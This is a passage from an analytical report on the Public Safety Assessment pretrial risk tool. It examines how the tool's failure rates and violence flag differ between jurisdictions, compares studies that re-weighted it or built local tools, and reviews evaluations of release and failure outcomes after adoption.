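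Moving from band 5 to band 6 doubles the number of calls, but the rise in new arrests is smaller than its standard error of about 3.4 points. Now that the county has local rates, it could reasonably merge the two columns or keep the extra calls.

The consequences are greater where a matrix recommends against release. Skog and Lacoe give the example of a jurisdiction that recommends against release for anyone whose chance of a new arrest is above 45%. That rule would apply to bands 5 and 6 by the developers' figures, but to nobody by Multnomah's or New Mexico's rates. In San Francisco it would apply to bands 2 to 6, which include 87% of the people the city released.

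### One person in two counties

A 40-year-old man would get the same scores in Portland and San Francisco if he had a pending charge, one nonviolent misdemeanor conviction, one nonviolent felony conviction, two missed hearings in the past two years, and a past jail sentence. His 9 NCA points would put him in band 6, and his 6 FTA points would put him in band 5.

The developers' figures put the rate of new arrests in this defendant's score band at 55%. A Portland judge who relied on them would overestimate his risk, since about a third of people in that band in Multnomah's data were booked into jail again before their cases ended. A San Francisco judge would underestimate it, since 74% of people in the band there had a new arrest. The developers' 35% rate for missed hearings would be too low in both places, since the rate was 43.6% in Multnomah and 69% in San Francisco.

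San Francisco's 74% includes misdemeanor arrests anywhere in the state, while Multnomah's 32.4% includes only bookings at the county's jail, so the rates don't show that the man is twice as dangerous in California. Band 6 also sets him apart from other defendants more in Multnomah than in San Francisco. Based on Multnomah's band counts, about 17% of everyone in the study had a new arrest, so the band 6 rate is nearly double the average. In San Francisco, 55% of everyone had a new arrest, so the band 6 rate is about a third higher than the average.

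Severson and colleagues suggest giving courts predicted probabilities, with some indication of their uncertainty, along with the scores. For this man, a local report would show about 32% in Portland and 74% in San Francisco. Judges would also need to know what the percentage measures, because a judge mainly worried about serious crime could easily mistake San Francisco's figure for a forecast of that.

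## The violence flag: a rare outcome and local definitions

Judges mainly concerned about serious crime can look at the PSA's separate flag for new violent criminal activity (NVCA), which marks people with at least 4 of the 7 violence points. The flag transfers less well between jurisdictions than the two main scales because each jurisdiction decides which offenses count as violent, new violent arrests are rare, and a yes-or-no result discards much of the information in the points.

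### Who decides what is violent

*Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* defines an offense as violent when a person causes or attempts to cause physical injury to someone else. This includes robbery and assault with injury but not threats or harassment. For other charges, staff consult an appendix of state statutes, which is blank in the standard document and marked "[Insert State]". According to APPR's *Guide to the PSA Violent Offense List*, a local policy team completes the list. In Multnomah County, a workgroup of judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers, victims' advocates and community representatives did so.

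A jurisdiction's list of violent offenses affects the points for the current charge and for past convictions. It also determines which new arrests researchers count as violent. A county that adds an offense to its list will therefore flag more people and record more violent arrests, even if nobody's behavior changes.

Burglary shows how much the lists differ. Lovins and Magnuson print Multnomah's list. The other entries in the table come from New Mexico Courts' *New Mexico Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2023), New Jersey Courts' *Public Safety Assessment New Jersey Risk Factor Definitions* (2018) and, for California, CPOC's *Public Safety Assessment Tool (PSA) Violent Offense Flag* (2025).

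| List | Which burglaries count as violent |
|---|---|
| Multnomah County | First-degree burglary |
| New Mexico | One subsection of aggravated burglary |
| New Jersey | Second-degree burglary only |
| California | No entry for burglary, but any charge with a "violent felony" allegation counts |

Suppose police in Portland charge the hypothetical 22-year-old with first-degree burglary after he breaks into an empty house. His pending charge and earlier conviction give him 2 points, the burglary adds 2 more, and the total of 4 triggers the flag. In New Mexico, ordinary burglary is not on the list, so his total would stay at 2.

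The gap is wider for someone with an earlier conviction for the same offense. A 30-year-old with one prior conviction for first-degree burglary and no pending charge, arrested for first-degree burglary again, would have 4 points in Multnomah: 2 for the current charge, 1 for having a conviction and 1 for having a violent one. If first-degree burglary were not on the list, he would have 1 point.

Whether burglary counts as violent can change the recommendation a defendant receives. In a letter asking New Jersey's courts to change the tool, the state's Office of the Attorney General (2017) described a man charged with burglary and theft while on release in another case and on probation for earlier offenses. He had no flag, and the recommendation was release with weekly reporting. If his burglary had counted as violent, he would have had at least 4 points, enough for a flag. At the time, a flag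 combined with a violent current charge led to a recommendation against release.

The lists also differ on other offenses. New Mexico counts negligent arson. New Jersey's rules exclude offenses based on negligence or recklessness, except homicide, although its list includes a simple assault committed by negligence. California's document warns courts not to substitute a definition from state law or local policy, but even with a shared definition, each state must decide which of its hundreds of statutes meet it.

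Staff may also lack the details they need to apply a list. Under New Mexico Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Definitions* (2023), they use a default when the court database does not give the subsection of a charge. The default for aggravated burglary is non-violent, so a burglary that involved violence may receive no points if the subsection is missing. Convictions from other states are even harder to classify. A participant quoted on the page for APPR's training course *PSA Violent Offense List* said that staff used to compare the other state's statute with their own and make their "best guess".

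### The argument over guns

The New Jersey prosecutors mainly complained that illegal gun possession did not count as violent. Their letter also asked the courts to add second-degree eluding, which means fleeing police in a vehicle in a way that endangers people. The courts changed the release recommendations for gun charges a month later, but their January 2019 list of violent offenses included neither crime. A later New Jersey bill, excerpted by BillTrack50, cites a September 2024 state report that still criticized the omission of several firearms crimes.

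Chicago had a similar dispute. According to The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray*, Mayor Lori Lightfoot raised concerns in 2019 that the PSA did not treat gun possession as violent. Court data showed that fewer than 1% of people charged with weapons possession committed a violent crime during release. That is weak support for adding the charge to the list as a predictor of violence, though the rate may be low partly because judges detained the people they considered most dangerous.

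Adding one offense to the list of violent offenses can change whether a defendant is flagged. In one of the prosecutors' examples, a 21-year-old on parole for illegal handgun possession was charged with robbing someone and leaving a deep cut over the victim's eye. The robbery gave him 2 points and his earlier conviction added 1, so he was not flagged. If gun possession had counted as violent, that conviction would have added a fourth point and triggered the flag. He would also have been flagged if he had been 20, because young people with violent charges get an extra point.

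### Flagged and unflagged people

The table shows how many released people had a new violent arrest or charge. Multnomah's figures come from Lovins and Magnuson, Harris's from APPR and Cook's from The Appeal. Bernalillo's come from *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024), which covers 22,387 felony cases.

| Place | Flagged | Not flagged | AUC of the flag |
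|---|---|---|---|
| Multnomah County, 2023–25 | 10.1% | 5.8% | 0.524 |
| Bernalillo County, 2017–23 | 8.7% | 4.0% | 0.571 |
| Harris County, 2017–19 | 10.2% | 3.6% | "fair" |
| Cook County, 2017–18 | about 1% | about 0.5% | – |

An earlier study of Bernalillo, published in 2021, also found an AUC of 0.57. In all four counties, flagged people had a higher rate than unflagged people, by a factor of 1.7 to 2.8. The rate among flagged people varies far more between counties, so the same flag indicates a risk that differs about tenfold between Chicago and Houston. The Appeal also reports a rate of 3% among flagged people in Kentucky and 14% in New Jersey's highest risk category.

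Different definitions probably explain part of the gap between Cook and the other counties. In Cook's top NCA band, 24% of released people faced a new charge of any kind, compared with 32.4% in Multnomah. The two counties' rates are much closer for new offenses overall than for violent ones, which suggests they count violence differently. How long researchers followed each case and whom judges released could also contribute.

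### Nine in ten, and ninety-nine in a hundred

In Multnomah, 485 people had the flag and 6,592 did not. Applying the rates in the table gives these approximate counts:

| | New violent arrest | No new violent arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 49 | 436 | 485 |
| Not flagged | 382 | 6,210 | 6,592 |

About nine in ten of the 485 flagged people had no new violent arrest. If the county had detained all 485 to prevent violence, it would have held 436 people unnecessarily, by this measure, and still released 382 of the 431 people who did have a new violent arrest. A random group of 485 unflagged people would have included about 28 with a new violent arrest, about 21 fewer than the flagged group.

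In Cook County, about 99 of every 100 flagged people who were released had no new violent charge, so the court would have had to detain about 100 of them to prevent one new violent charge.

The rarity of violence accounts for much of the difference. In Bernalillo, 31% of people with a new violent arrest had the flag, compared with 16% of everyone else. If a flag marked the same shares of each group in a place where 0.5% of released people had a new violent arrest, about 0.9% of flagged people would have one. This is close to Cook's result, so the flag there could be separating people about as well as in Bernalillo, even though nearly everyone it marks has no new violent arrest.

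These figures cover only people who left jail. More than half of Cook's "high risk" defendants stayed in jail until their cases ended, and they might have had a higher rate if released. Multnomah's figures are a cleaner test in one respect, because judges there did not see the flag and could not have detained anyone because of it, though they could still see the charges and criminal records behind it.

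### Why the full scale scores higher

The AUC of a yes-or-no flag is one half plus half the difference between the share of people with the outcome who had the flag and the share of people without the outcome who had it. In Multnomah, 49 of the 431 people with the outcome (11.4%) and 436 of the 6,646 without it (6.6%) had the flag, so the AUC is 0.5 + (0.114 − 0.066)/2, or 0.524.

The result is low mainly because most comparisons are ties. If researchers pair a person who had a new violent arrest with one who did not, both have the same flag status in about 84% of pairs, and each tie counts as half a success.

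RTI's studies used the full violence scale, which can rank two unflagged people. APPR reports AUCs of 0.65 in Fulton County, 0.66 in Pierce and 0.64 in Thurston. In Pierce, the violence scale had a higher AUC than either of the main scales. But these counties differ from Multnomah in many ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the advantage comes from using the full scale.

Severson and Ferguson tested the flag and the scale on the same Bernalillo cases and found AUCs of 0.571 and 0.623. About 63% of the pairs compared tie on the flag. The scale ranks the other pairs in the same order as the flag, so the whole gain must come from the tied pairs. On those, the scale's AUC averages 0.58, compared with 0.50 for the flag.

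In the developers' own figures, the rate of new violent arrests tripled between the bottom of the scale and the step just below the cutoff, yet everyone in that range is labeled "not flagged". People one step higher are flagged, although their risk is almost the same as that of people just below the cutoff.

Severson and Ferguson also suggest that the AUC is low because violent arrests are rare and give the model fewer examples to learn from. This second explanation is less convincing, because the PSA's points were fixed before anyone collected the Bernalillo data and the AUC does not depend on the base rate. Rarity makes the estimate noisier but does not push it toward 0.5.

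### Results by race

In Bernalillo, the flag's AUC for Black defendants was 0.530, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.471 to 0.589. The interval includes 0.5, so the flag may do no better than chance for this group. Other groups' AUCs ranged from 0.556 for Hispanic defendants to 0.626 for Native American defendants, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Only about 108 of the 1,690 Black defendants had a new violent arrest, which is too few for a precise estimate. The full scale's AUC for Black defendants was somewhat higher, at 0.578.

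Multnomah's results were the opposite. Lovins and Magnuson found that the flag worked best for Black people, at 0.546, compared with 0.513 for Hispanic people and 0.507 for white people. Among Black people, 16.8% of those flagged had a new violent arrest, against 8.6% of those not flagged. Among white people the figures were 6.6% and 5.3%, so the flag barely distinguished higher-risk people from lower-risk people. Neither study supports a general claim about which group the flag works worst for, and a county cannot rely on another county's results to answer that question.

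### Withholding, dropping or keeping the flag

When Multnomah adopted the PSA in 2023, officials decided to calculate the flag with their own list for testing but leave it off the judge's report. Lovins and Magnuson endorsed that decision after seeing the AUC of 0.524. They also say that jurisdictions across the country have consistently found the flag unreliable. That claim is too strong, since researchers rated the flag "fair" in Harris, Kane and Bernalillo counties, though the evidence for it was weak in McLean County.

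Critics say the flag makes a small risk look large. The Appeal quotes risk-assessment researchers who argue that a tool designed only for accuracy would predict that every defendant is unlikely to commit a violent crime before trial. In 2019, Kentucky's training materials still stated that flagged people were 17 times more likely to commit violence, although a study of the state's data had found a rate of 3% among flagged people and 1% among defendants overall. A court spokesperson called the 17-times figure a mistake.

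Sandra Mayson, a law professor, makes a moral objection that better statistics would not resolve. Under her "parity principle", a court should detain an accused person only for a level of danger that would justify detaining someone who faces no charges. A 3% chance of violence, for example, would justify jailing a defendant only if it would also justify jailing any other member of the public. Mayson still sees a use for tools that give judges actual probabilities, partly because they show how low the risk is for most people.

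The main argument for keeping the flag is that flagged people have a higher rate of new violent arrests. APPR emphasizes that the flag was associated with a threefold increase in such arrests in Harris County. Arnold Ventures told The Appeal that the PSA's "focus and functionality remain consistent" in every location, and that each place can consider local factors when it sets release conditions. This defense is stronger where the flag leads to closer supervision than where it leads to detention. If one in ten flagged people goes on to have a new violent arrest, a weekly phone call for each of the ten is a small burden compared with jailing them all.

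Both sides tend to treat the flag and the violence points as the same thing. Lovins and Magnuson tested only the flag, although their data included the item scores needed to calculate the full violence score. Their result is a good reason not to show judges the flag, but it does not show that the violence points are useless in Portland. Severson and Ferguson suggest that New Mexico consider showing judges the full violence score instead. That would give judges a better ranking of defendants, but each score would still depend on the local list of violent offenses, and judges would need to see the local arrest rate for it.

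## Experiments that fit the model to local data

To test whether local weights would rank people better than the official ones, researchers have to estimate them from local records and compare both sets on the same people. Very few researchers have published such a test of the PSA.

*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism Prediction* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) describes the closest thing to an experiment that fits the PSA to local data. The researchers fitted models to records from Kentucky and from Broward County, Florida, and tested each place's models on the other place's defendants. They also measured how well the PSA did in both. Arnold Ventures paid for part of the work.

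### Two places, nine models

The Kentucky data covered 250,778 people whom court staff had scored with the PSA. The Broward data came from the news organization ProPublica, which published the records of 11,757 people in 2016 while investigating COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that Broward used in pretrial decisions. Wang's team could compute PSA scores for only 1,954 of those people.

The team took one charge per person as the starting point and checked whether a new charge followed within six months or two years. In Kentucky, a new charge counted only if it led to a conviction, but in Broward any new charge counted, because requiring convictions would have left only 1,297 records.

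They then trained nine kinds of model. Five were standard prediction methods, including logistic regression and boosted trees, which add up the results of many small decision trees and are hard to follow. The other four were simple enough for a person to read. One of these, RiskSLIM, produces a short points table like the PSA.

For the transfer test, the team limited the models to features that both datasets contained. It divided one place's records into five parts and trained each model on four. It then tested the model on the fifth part, to measure performance in the same place, and on all the records from the other place, to measure performance elsewhere. It did this five times, leaving out a different part each time, and averaged the results.

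The table shows the AUCs of six of the nine models for any new charge within two years.

| Model | Broward people, Broward model | Broward people, Kentucky model | Kentucky people, Kentucky model | Kentucky people, Broward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.669 | 0.615 | 0.739 | 0.664 |
| Random forest | 0.657 | 0.619 | 0.752 | 0.701 |
| Boosted trees | 0.659 | 0.617 | 0.757 | 0.689 |
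| Single decision tree | 0.629 | 0.595 | 0.746 | 0.626 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.663 | 0.612 | 0.750 | 0.704 |
| RiskSLIM points table | 0.622 | 0.568 | 0.704 | 0.649 |

Every model had a lower AUC when trained on the other jurisdiction's data than when trained on local data. On Broward's defendants, training on Kentucky data lowered the AUC of the five standard models by 0.035 to 0.060. On Kentucky's defendants, training on Broward data lowered it by 0.051 to 0.086 for the five standard models and by 0.046 to 0.120 for the four simpler ones.

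The larger losses in Kentucky are partly due to sample size, since the Broward models were trained on about 1,560 records and the Kentucky models on about 200,000. Training the Kentucky models on only 1,560 records would have separated the effect of sample size from the effect of location. Sample size doesn't explain the losses in Broward, where the Kentucky models did worse than the local models despite having more than 100 times as much training data.

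A larger dataset from elsewhere sometimes worked better than local data. For new charges within six months, single decision trees trained in Kentucky ranked Broward's defendants better than trees trained in Broward on four of the six types of crime studied. Decision trees need a lot of data, and Broward's 1,560 records were evidently too few.

### Age and the two scorecards

Wang's team looked at age to find out why the models performed poorly outside the region where they were trained. In Kentucky, the chance of a new conviction was highest for people in their early to mid thirties. In Broward, the chance of a new charge was highest between ages 18 and 29, then fell.

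The difference is visible in the points tables that RiskSLIM produced for the two-year outcome.

| Broward County | Points | Kentucky | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 31 or younger at current charge | 1 | Two or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Four or more prior misdemeanor charges | 1 | Three or more prior arrests | 1 more |
| Any charge in the past three years | 1 | Five or more prior arrests | 1 more |

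Both tables convert the total into a probability with the same formula:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(2 − points))

This gives 12% for no points, 27% for one, 50% for two and 73% for three.

The hypothetical 22-year-old has a pending charge, one old misdemeanor conviction and one missed hearing. In Broward he would get one point for his age and one for the recent charge, which means a 50% chance of a new charge. In Kentucky he would get no points, because only prior arrests that led to a conviction count and one is too few to score. His chance of a new conviction would be 12%. Much of this gap comes from the difference between new charges and new convictions: 45.5% of everyone in the Broward data had a new charge within two years, while only 20.4% of everyone in the Kentucky data had a new conviction. Turning 23 would move him down a band on the PSA but would change neither estimate.

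Wang and colleagues print twelve points tables from Kentucky in their appendix. Two of them use age, the ones for violent crimes and for felonies within two years, although they write that none do. Nearly all of the Broward tables use age, so the two places still differ.

Another of their Kentucky models helps show whether youth adds risk among people with similar records, which the PSA's validation there left open. The model, a logistic regression on yes-or-no questions, estimates how much each factor adds to the log odds when the others stay the same. Being 22 instead of 30 adds 0.06, which multiplies the odds by 1.06. A pending charge adds 0.39, which multiplies them by 1.47. Youth is worth two-thirds as much as a pending charge in the PSA (2 points against 3), but about 15% as much in this model.

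This result is the best available evidence that at least one of the PSA's weights does not suit Kentucky. The evidence is indirect, because the model predicts convictions over two years instead of arrests before trial. The fitting method also shrinks weak effects toward zero, so the true effect of youth may be somewhat larger than estimated.

### The PSA against the local models

The next table compares the PSA's new-arrest points with three local models, each of which could use every feature in its own jurisdiction's data. All figures are AUCs for any new charge, as defined locally.

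| | Broward, six months | Broward, two years | Kentucky, six months | Kentucky, two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA | 0.577 | 0.605 | 0.718 | 0.711 |
| RiskSLIM points table | 0.585 | 0.624 | 0.737 | 0.708 |
| Logistic regression | 0.625 | 0.670 | 0.761 | 0.745 |
| Boosted trees | 0.623 | 0.655 | 0.785 | 0.759 |

The larger local models beat the PSA by 3.4 to 6.7 points. The short points tables had a much smaller advantage, and in Kentucky the three-line table did no better than the PSA over two years. A count of a person's earlier arrests, with cutoffs chosen from Kentucky data, matched the PSA's seven factors there.

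These gains come from several sources. The Kentucky models could use up to 40 features, including the PSA's own factors. Wang's team did not build a version of the PSA with new weights. Such a version would have used only the PSA's factors, so it would probably have gained less than the full logistic regression, which beat the PSA by 3.4 points over two years and 4.3 over six months.

The local models also had the advantage of training on the outcome that the test measured, convictions within two years, whereas the PSA's developers had fitted it to pretrial failures. The choice of outcome and cases has a large effect on AUC. The PSA's AUC for new arrests in Kentucky was 0.650 in the validation by DeMichele's group and 0.711 here, a difference about as large as most of the gains from the local models.

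The PSA transferred fairly well between jurisdictions compared with models trained in a single place. In Kentucky it ranked people better than all nine models trained in Broward, the best of which reached 0.704. In Broward it performed about as well as the models trained in Kentucky, which ranged from 0.568 to 0.619. One would expect this because the developers had picked factors that worked across many jurisdictions. Kentucky had also supplied some of the PSA's data, which may have helped it there.

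### Convictions in one place, charges in the other

Wang and colleagues conclude that each place should have its own model and update it over time. Their experiment supports this less directly than it seems to, because the two datasets contain different kinds of information.

The two datasets define inputs differently, as well as the outcome. In Kentucky, "prior arrests" counted only arrests that led to a conviction, while in Broward it counted all arrests. Suppose a man in Broward has five prior arrests and no convictions. Under Kentucky's definition he has no prior arrests, and the Kentucky points table would give him a predicted risk of 12%. Under Broward's definition he has five, and the same table would give him 73%. A model moved between these datasets would lose accuracy even if defendants in Kentucky and Florida behaved identically.

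Counties do define and record things differently, so this is part of what happens when a tool is moved to a new place. But the PSA's rules are meant to prevent it by fixing what counts as a conviction or a missed hearing. The losses of 3.5 to 12.0 points are therefore a poor estimate of what the PSA loses, because they come from models trained on one place's records and then tested on another's.

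Broward's sample is also small enough for chance to affect the AUC comparisons. With 1,954 people, the standard error of an AUC near 0.65 is about 0.012. The PSA's 6.5-point gap behind logistic regression is too large to be due to chance, but its 1.9-point gap behind the RiskSLIM table could be.

### What a few AUC points mean for 1,000 people

To see the size of these gains, suppose a county releases 1,000 people, 200 of whom will be arrested again, and has enough staff to supervise the 200 with the highest scores. If the scores of people who would be arrested again and the scores of those who wouldn't follow bell curves of equal width, the AUC determines how many of the 200 supervised people would be arrested again.

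| AUC | Supervised people who would fail | Supervised people who would not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 40 | 160 |
| 0.65 | 67 | 133 |
| 0.68 | 73 | 127 |
| 0.70 | 78 | 122 |
| 0.75 | 89 | 111 |

With each extra AUC point, about two more of the right people are supervised and about two fewer are supervised unnecessarily. By this measure, the gains of the larger local models over the PSA amount to between 7 and 15 people in every 1,000. That is a real benefit, particularly if the 200 are jailed instead of supervised, but even with an AUC of 0.75, more than half of them would not have been arrested.

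An error in the failure rate can affect many more people. Among 100 Kentucky defendants in NCA band 5, a judge relying on the developers' figure would expect 48 new arrests, but there would be 20. New weights would not fix this error unless someone also told the judge the local rate.

### King County's own tool

King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, had the money and data to re-weight its own tool, the Personal Recognizance Interview & Needs Screen (PRINS), which Ursino and colleagues compared with the PSA. PRINS combines criminal records with an interview about housing, work and drug use. Washington State University developed version 1.0 from interviews with 9,104 people in 2011 and 2012, and the county began using it in 2019.

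In 2021, the county hired the Nebraska Center for Justice Research, at the University of Nebraska Omaha, to test and improve it. Hamilton, Kigerl and colleagues reported the results in *Personal Recognizance Interview & Needs Screen (PRINS) Evaluation and Revalidation*. Hamilton, Ursino and Kigerl also wrote about the tool's development in *Advancing pretrial assessments*, which suggests that they were not outside evaluators. The group estimated new weights for version 2.0 from the records of 28,147 people whom the county had assessed. It then scored the same people on the PSA and Virginia's pretrial tool.

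| Outcome | PRINS 1.0 | PRINS 2.0 | PSA | Virginia tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed hearing | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Any new offense | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Violent offense | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Property offense | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Drug offense | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The unchanged PSA predicted missed hearings 5 points better than PRINS 1.0, the first version of the county's own tool. It predicted violent offenses slightly better and new offenses overall slightly worse. A local tool is therefore not necessarily better than an imported one. PRINS 1.0 was built on local data from 2011 and 2012, so by 2019 its weights were almost as old as the PSA's.

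Version 2.0 had a higher AUC than the PSA on every outcome. The margin was 3 points for missed hearings, 6 for any new offense and 4 for violent offenses, the three outcomes the PSA's scales are meant to predict. The comparison is less fair for property and drug offenses, because the PSA has no scales for them. Hamilton and colleagues report an average advantage of 8 points, but the seven AUCs they print for each tool, including those for felonies and domestic violence, give an average of about 6.

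Besides re-weighting, the group added four measures. Two of them split a person's missed hearings into those from the past two years and those from before, as the PSA does, and a third recorded whether the person had ever been in prison. Part of the 8-point improvement in predicting missed hearings may therefore come from the added measures, some of them close to the PSA's, rather than from the new weights. The group checked the weights by repeatedly fitting them to most of the cases and testing them on the rest. This protects against overfitting but does not show how well the weights would work for later defendants.

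Version 1.0 labeled 26% of people "high risk," and 31% of them missed a hearing. Version 2.0 labeled 25% of people high risk for missed hearings, and 43% of them missed one. In a group of 1,000, the new label would cover about 108 people who miss a hearing, compared with 81 under the old one. The old label seems to have combined missed hearings and new offenses in a single rating, which would make the new one look better by comparison.

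Localization also narrowed the racial gap in AUC. The average AUC was 4 points lower for Black defendants than for white defendants in version 1.0 and 2 points lower in version 2.0.

All of this depends on an interview, and the county's staff could assess only about half of the eligible defendants. The PSA may help a court more, even though its ranking is somewhat worse, because it covers nearly everyone in jail.

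### Nine Oregon counties

Of these studies, the one with the smallest sample found the largest gain from re-weighting. *The Pretrial Predictive Validity of the Public Safety Checklist* (Campbell, Henning and colleagues, 2022) tested two tools on 9,573 people whom nine Oregon counties had released before trial. The tools were the Virginia tool and the Public Safety Checklist, an automated Oregon tool for people on probation or parole, which some counties had borrowed for pretrial decisions. The study did not test the PSA. Arnold Ventures was one of its funders.

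The checklist's property crime scale turned out to be good at predicting missed hearings, but its performance varied widely between counties in the same state, with an AUC of 0.554 in one and 0.734 in another. Campbell and colleagues keep the counties anonymous, so readers can't check what sets them apart.

Three counties were using the Virginia tool with its original weights and had enough data to test it. Its AUC for predicting missed hearings was 0.579 in County B, 0.627 in County G and 0.624 in County I. When the team re-weighted the tool's eight items for County B, the AUC there rose to 0.683. The team calls this "a basic effort" that any county using the tool could easily repeat.

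However, County B had only 173 cases. If 38% of them involved a missed hearing, as in the nine counties together, about 66 people missed court. A regression that estimates eight weights from so little data will pick up chance patterns. Even if all eight items were unrelated to missing court, weights fitted to these 173 people would have an AUC of about 0.62 when tested on the same people. So if the team tested the new weights on the cases it had used to fit them, much of the gain could disappear with new defendants.

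County B was also a strange place to start, because the checklist did badly there too, with AUCs for missed hearings between 0.48 and 0.55 on its three scales. When two unrelated tools fail in the same county, the cause may be the county's records or how it handles missed hearings, and new weights cannot fix either. County G had 1,469 cases and County I had 2,658, so re-weighting the tool there would have been a much better test. The team said it was offering the counties suggested weights and would give each county its own findings directly.

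Hamilton and colleagues also describe Santa Barbara County, California, which adopted the Virginia tool in 2016. They report that adjusting the tool's items and weights to local data notably improved its accuracy and reduced the differences by race and sex.

### RTI's plan for a localized PSA

RTI International was APPR's national research partner from 2019 to 2024 and studied six places that were changing their pretrial systems, including Fulton County, Georgia. According to APPR's description of the project, RTI planned to use local data to adapt the PSA for each place and then compare the adapted version's performance with the original's. The aim was to improve the PSA's accuracy and reduce statistical bias.

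The plan promised four products:

- a validation and bias report for each of the six places
- instructions for scoring a localized PSA, if it improved on the original
- the code for the statistical models, in a public archive
- free software that other places could use to produce their own validity and bias reports

RTI did some of this work, publishing validations for Fulton, Pierce and Thurston counties in January 2023. *Testing predictive biases at the intersection of race-ethnicity and sex* (Demichele, Silver and colleagues, 2024) then evaluated the assessment across several sites.

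No results from the localization work appear to be public. In July 2026, two years after the partnership ended, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *APPR Research* page still said that RTI "will study" how the PSA's general design affects its performance in a single place, and that localizing the tool "has the potential" to make it more accurate.

RTI may not have finished the work, or may have finished it without publishing. It may also have found that local weights made no difference, in which case the plan did not promise any scoring instructions. That finding would be valuable, because if new weights did not help in six different places, counties could stop worrying about the points and concentrate on their failure rates.

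Among the studies APPR lists, one from November 2023 by DeMichele, Inkpen, Silver and Walker comes closest to altering the PSA. The official NCA scale counts convictions and jail sentences from a person's whole adult life. The researchers used jail records from one large jurisdiction to test limits of one to ten years on that period. They found that a shorter period reduced the share of Black people scored as high risk, with no loss of accuracy. They redefined the scale's items but did not try to fit new weights. The study shows that versions other than the official one can work, and that a change can have benefits that the AUC does not measure.

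The latest local studies, from South Dakota, New Mexico and Oregon, kept the official points, although at least one had the data to try new ones. Lovins and Magnuson had the item scores for 7,077 people in Multnomah County, about 1,200 of whom had a new arrest. That is a much better basis for new weights than County B's 173 cases. A researcher could fit new weights to the earlier cases and compare them with the official points on the later ones. Wang's team suggests starting from a general model and adjusting it with a small amount of local data, which would suit smaller counties.

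## What happened to release, court appearance and arrests after adoption

Better weights or more accurate failure rates help a defendant only if they change what a judge or court officer does. Most studies of whether a tool changes those decisions compare a place before and after adoption. Researchers also ran randomized trials in Dane County, Wisconsin, and in Utah, where judges saw the PSA report in some cases and not in others.

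### Before and after

*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, by the law professor Megan Stevenson, examines a 2011 Kentucky law that made pretrial assessment mandatory. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, and it rose more for those rated low or moderate risk. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase was gone. According to APPR's summary, people rated more likely to fail were released less often under the law, so total releases rose only slightly. Within a couple of years, the total release rate was lower than before the law.

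The study measures the effect of making risk assessment mandatory, since Kentucky's courts were already scoring defendants when the law passed. They were using their own older tool, and replacing it with the PSA in 2013 evidently did not restore the gain.

Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, found an even shorter-lived effect in Travis County, Texas, which introduced a risk assessment policy overnight. Bonds that required no payment rose by 6.5 percent and pretrial detention fell by 8.5 percent, but neither change lasted more than two months. Violent crime before trial did not increase, though there was some sign that nonviolent crime did.

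The best-known evaluation of the PSA is MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, which covers Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where the PSA replaced another tool in 2014. Afterwards, judges relied less on money bail, and fewer defendants stayed in jail than MDRC would have expected without the changes. MDRC found no evidence of a change in the share who made all their court appearances or in the share charged with new crimes, even though a larger share of defendants faced felony charges. Guilty pleas and convictions fell, perhaps because defendants who had already been released had less reason to plead guilty.

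However, most of the change came at a magistrate hearing, before staff had completed the PSA report. MDRC concluded that the report could have had only a small effect on release conditions. According to APPR, the researchers suggested that adopting the tool had changed the local culture. If so, a tool that assigned points differently might have had the same effect.

The table adds four places, using APPR's summaries.

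| Place | Release or detention | Failures | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, 2017 | Less time in jail in the month after arrest | Virtually unchanged | Money bail almost disappeared; more summonses instead of arrests |
| Lucas County, Ohio, 2015 | Release rate 70% just after launch, later above 80% | Missed hearings 30% to 24%; new arrests 20% to 15% | Almost 1,600 fewer jail bookings a year |
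| Cook County, Illinois, 2017 | Release rate 72% to 81% | About 83% had no new arrest, before and after | Fewer bonds that required payment |
| Yakima County, Washington | Release rate 53% to 73% | No significant difference | Fewer bonds that required payment |

New Jersey began using the PSA on the same day it began allowing people to be detained without bail, so comparing years cannot separate the effects of the two changes. The jail population also began falling well before the reform, from 15,006 in 2012.

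Yakima's finding of no difference is weak evidence because the study had only 250 cases from each period. At those release rates, it compared about 133 released people with about 183. If around 30% of them missed court, the rate could have changed by as much as ten percentage points without the study reliably detecting it.

Only Lucas County reported a clear fall in failures. New violent arrests also fell, from 6% to 4%. The county was booking fewer people on minor charges and more on serious ones, which would be expected to raise failure rates, so the change in charges doesn't readily explain the improvement. But the county had introduced other changes along with the PSA, and the study doesn't show whether the PSA or the other changes mattered. The same team could not reproduce an earlier report on Lucas County, published in 2016, which suggests that the results depend heavily on how analysts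 assemble the county's records.

If Lucas County's improvement was real and the people released before and after the reform were otherwise similar, the odds of a missed hearing fell by about 26% and the odds of a new arrest by about 29%. Failure rates calculated before the reform would then have been too high for every score afterwards.

### A trial with and without the report

Dane County, which includes Madison, made several changes around the time it adopted the PSA. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, list a faster first hearing, less frequent drug testing, more text-message reminders and more citations in place of arrests. A before-and-after study could not have separated the effects of these changes from the effect of the tool, but a randomized trial can because the changes affect both groups equally.

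A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff calculated the PSA for all of them. If the number was even, the prosecutor, the defense lawyer and the court commissioner who held the first hearing received a printout with the scores, the nine factors and the recommendation from the county's matrix. If it was odd, nobody at the hearing received the printout. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and researchers followed each case for two years.

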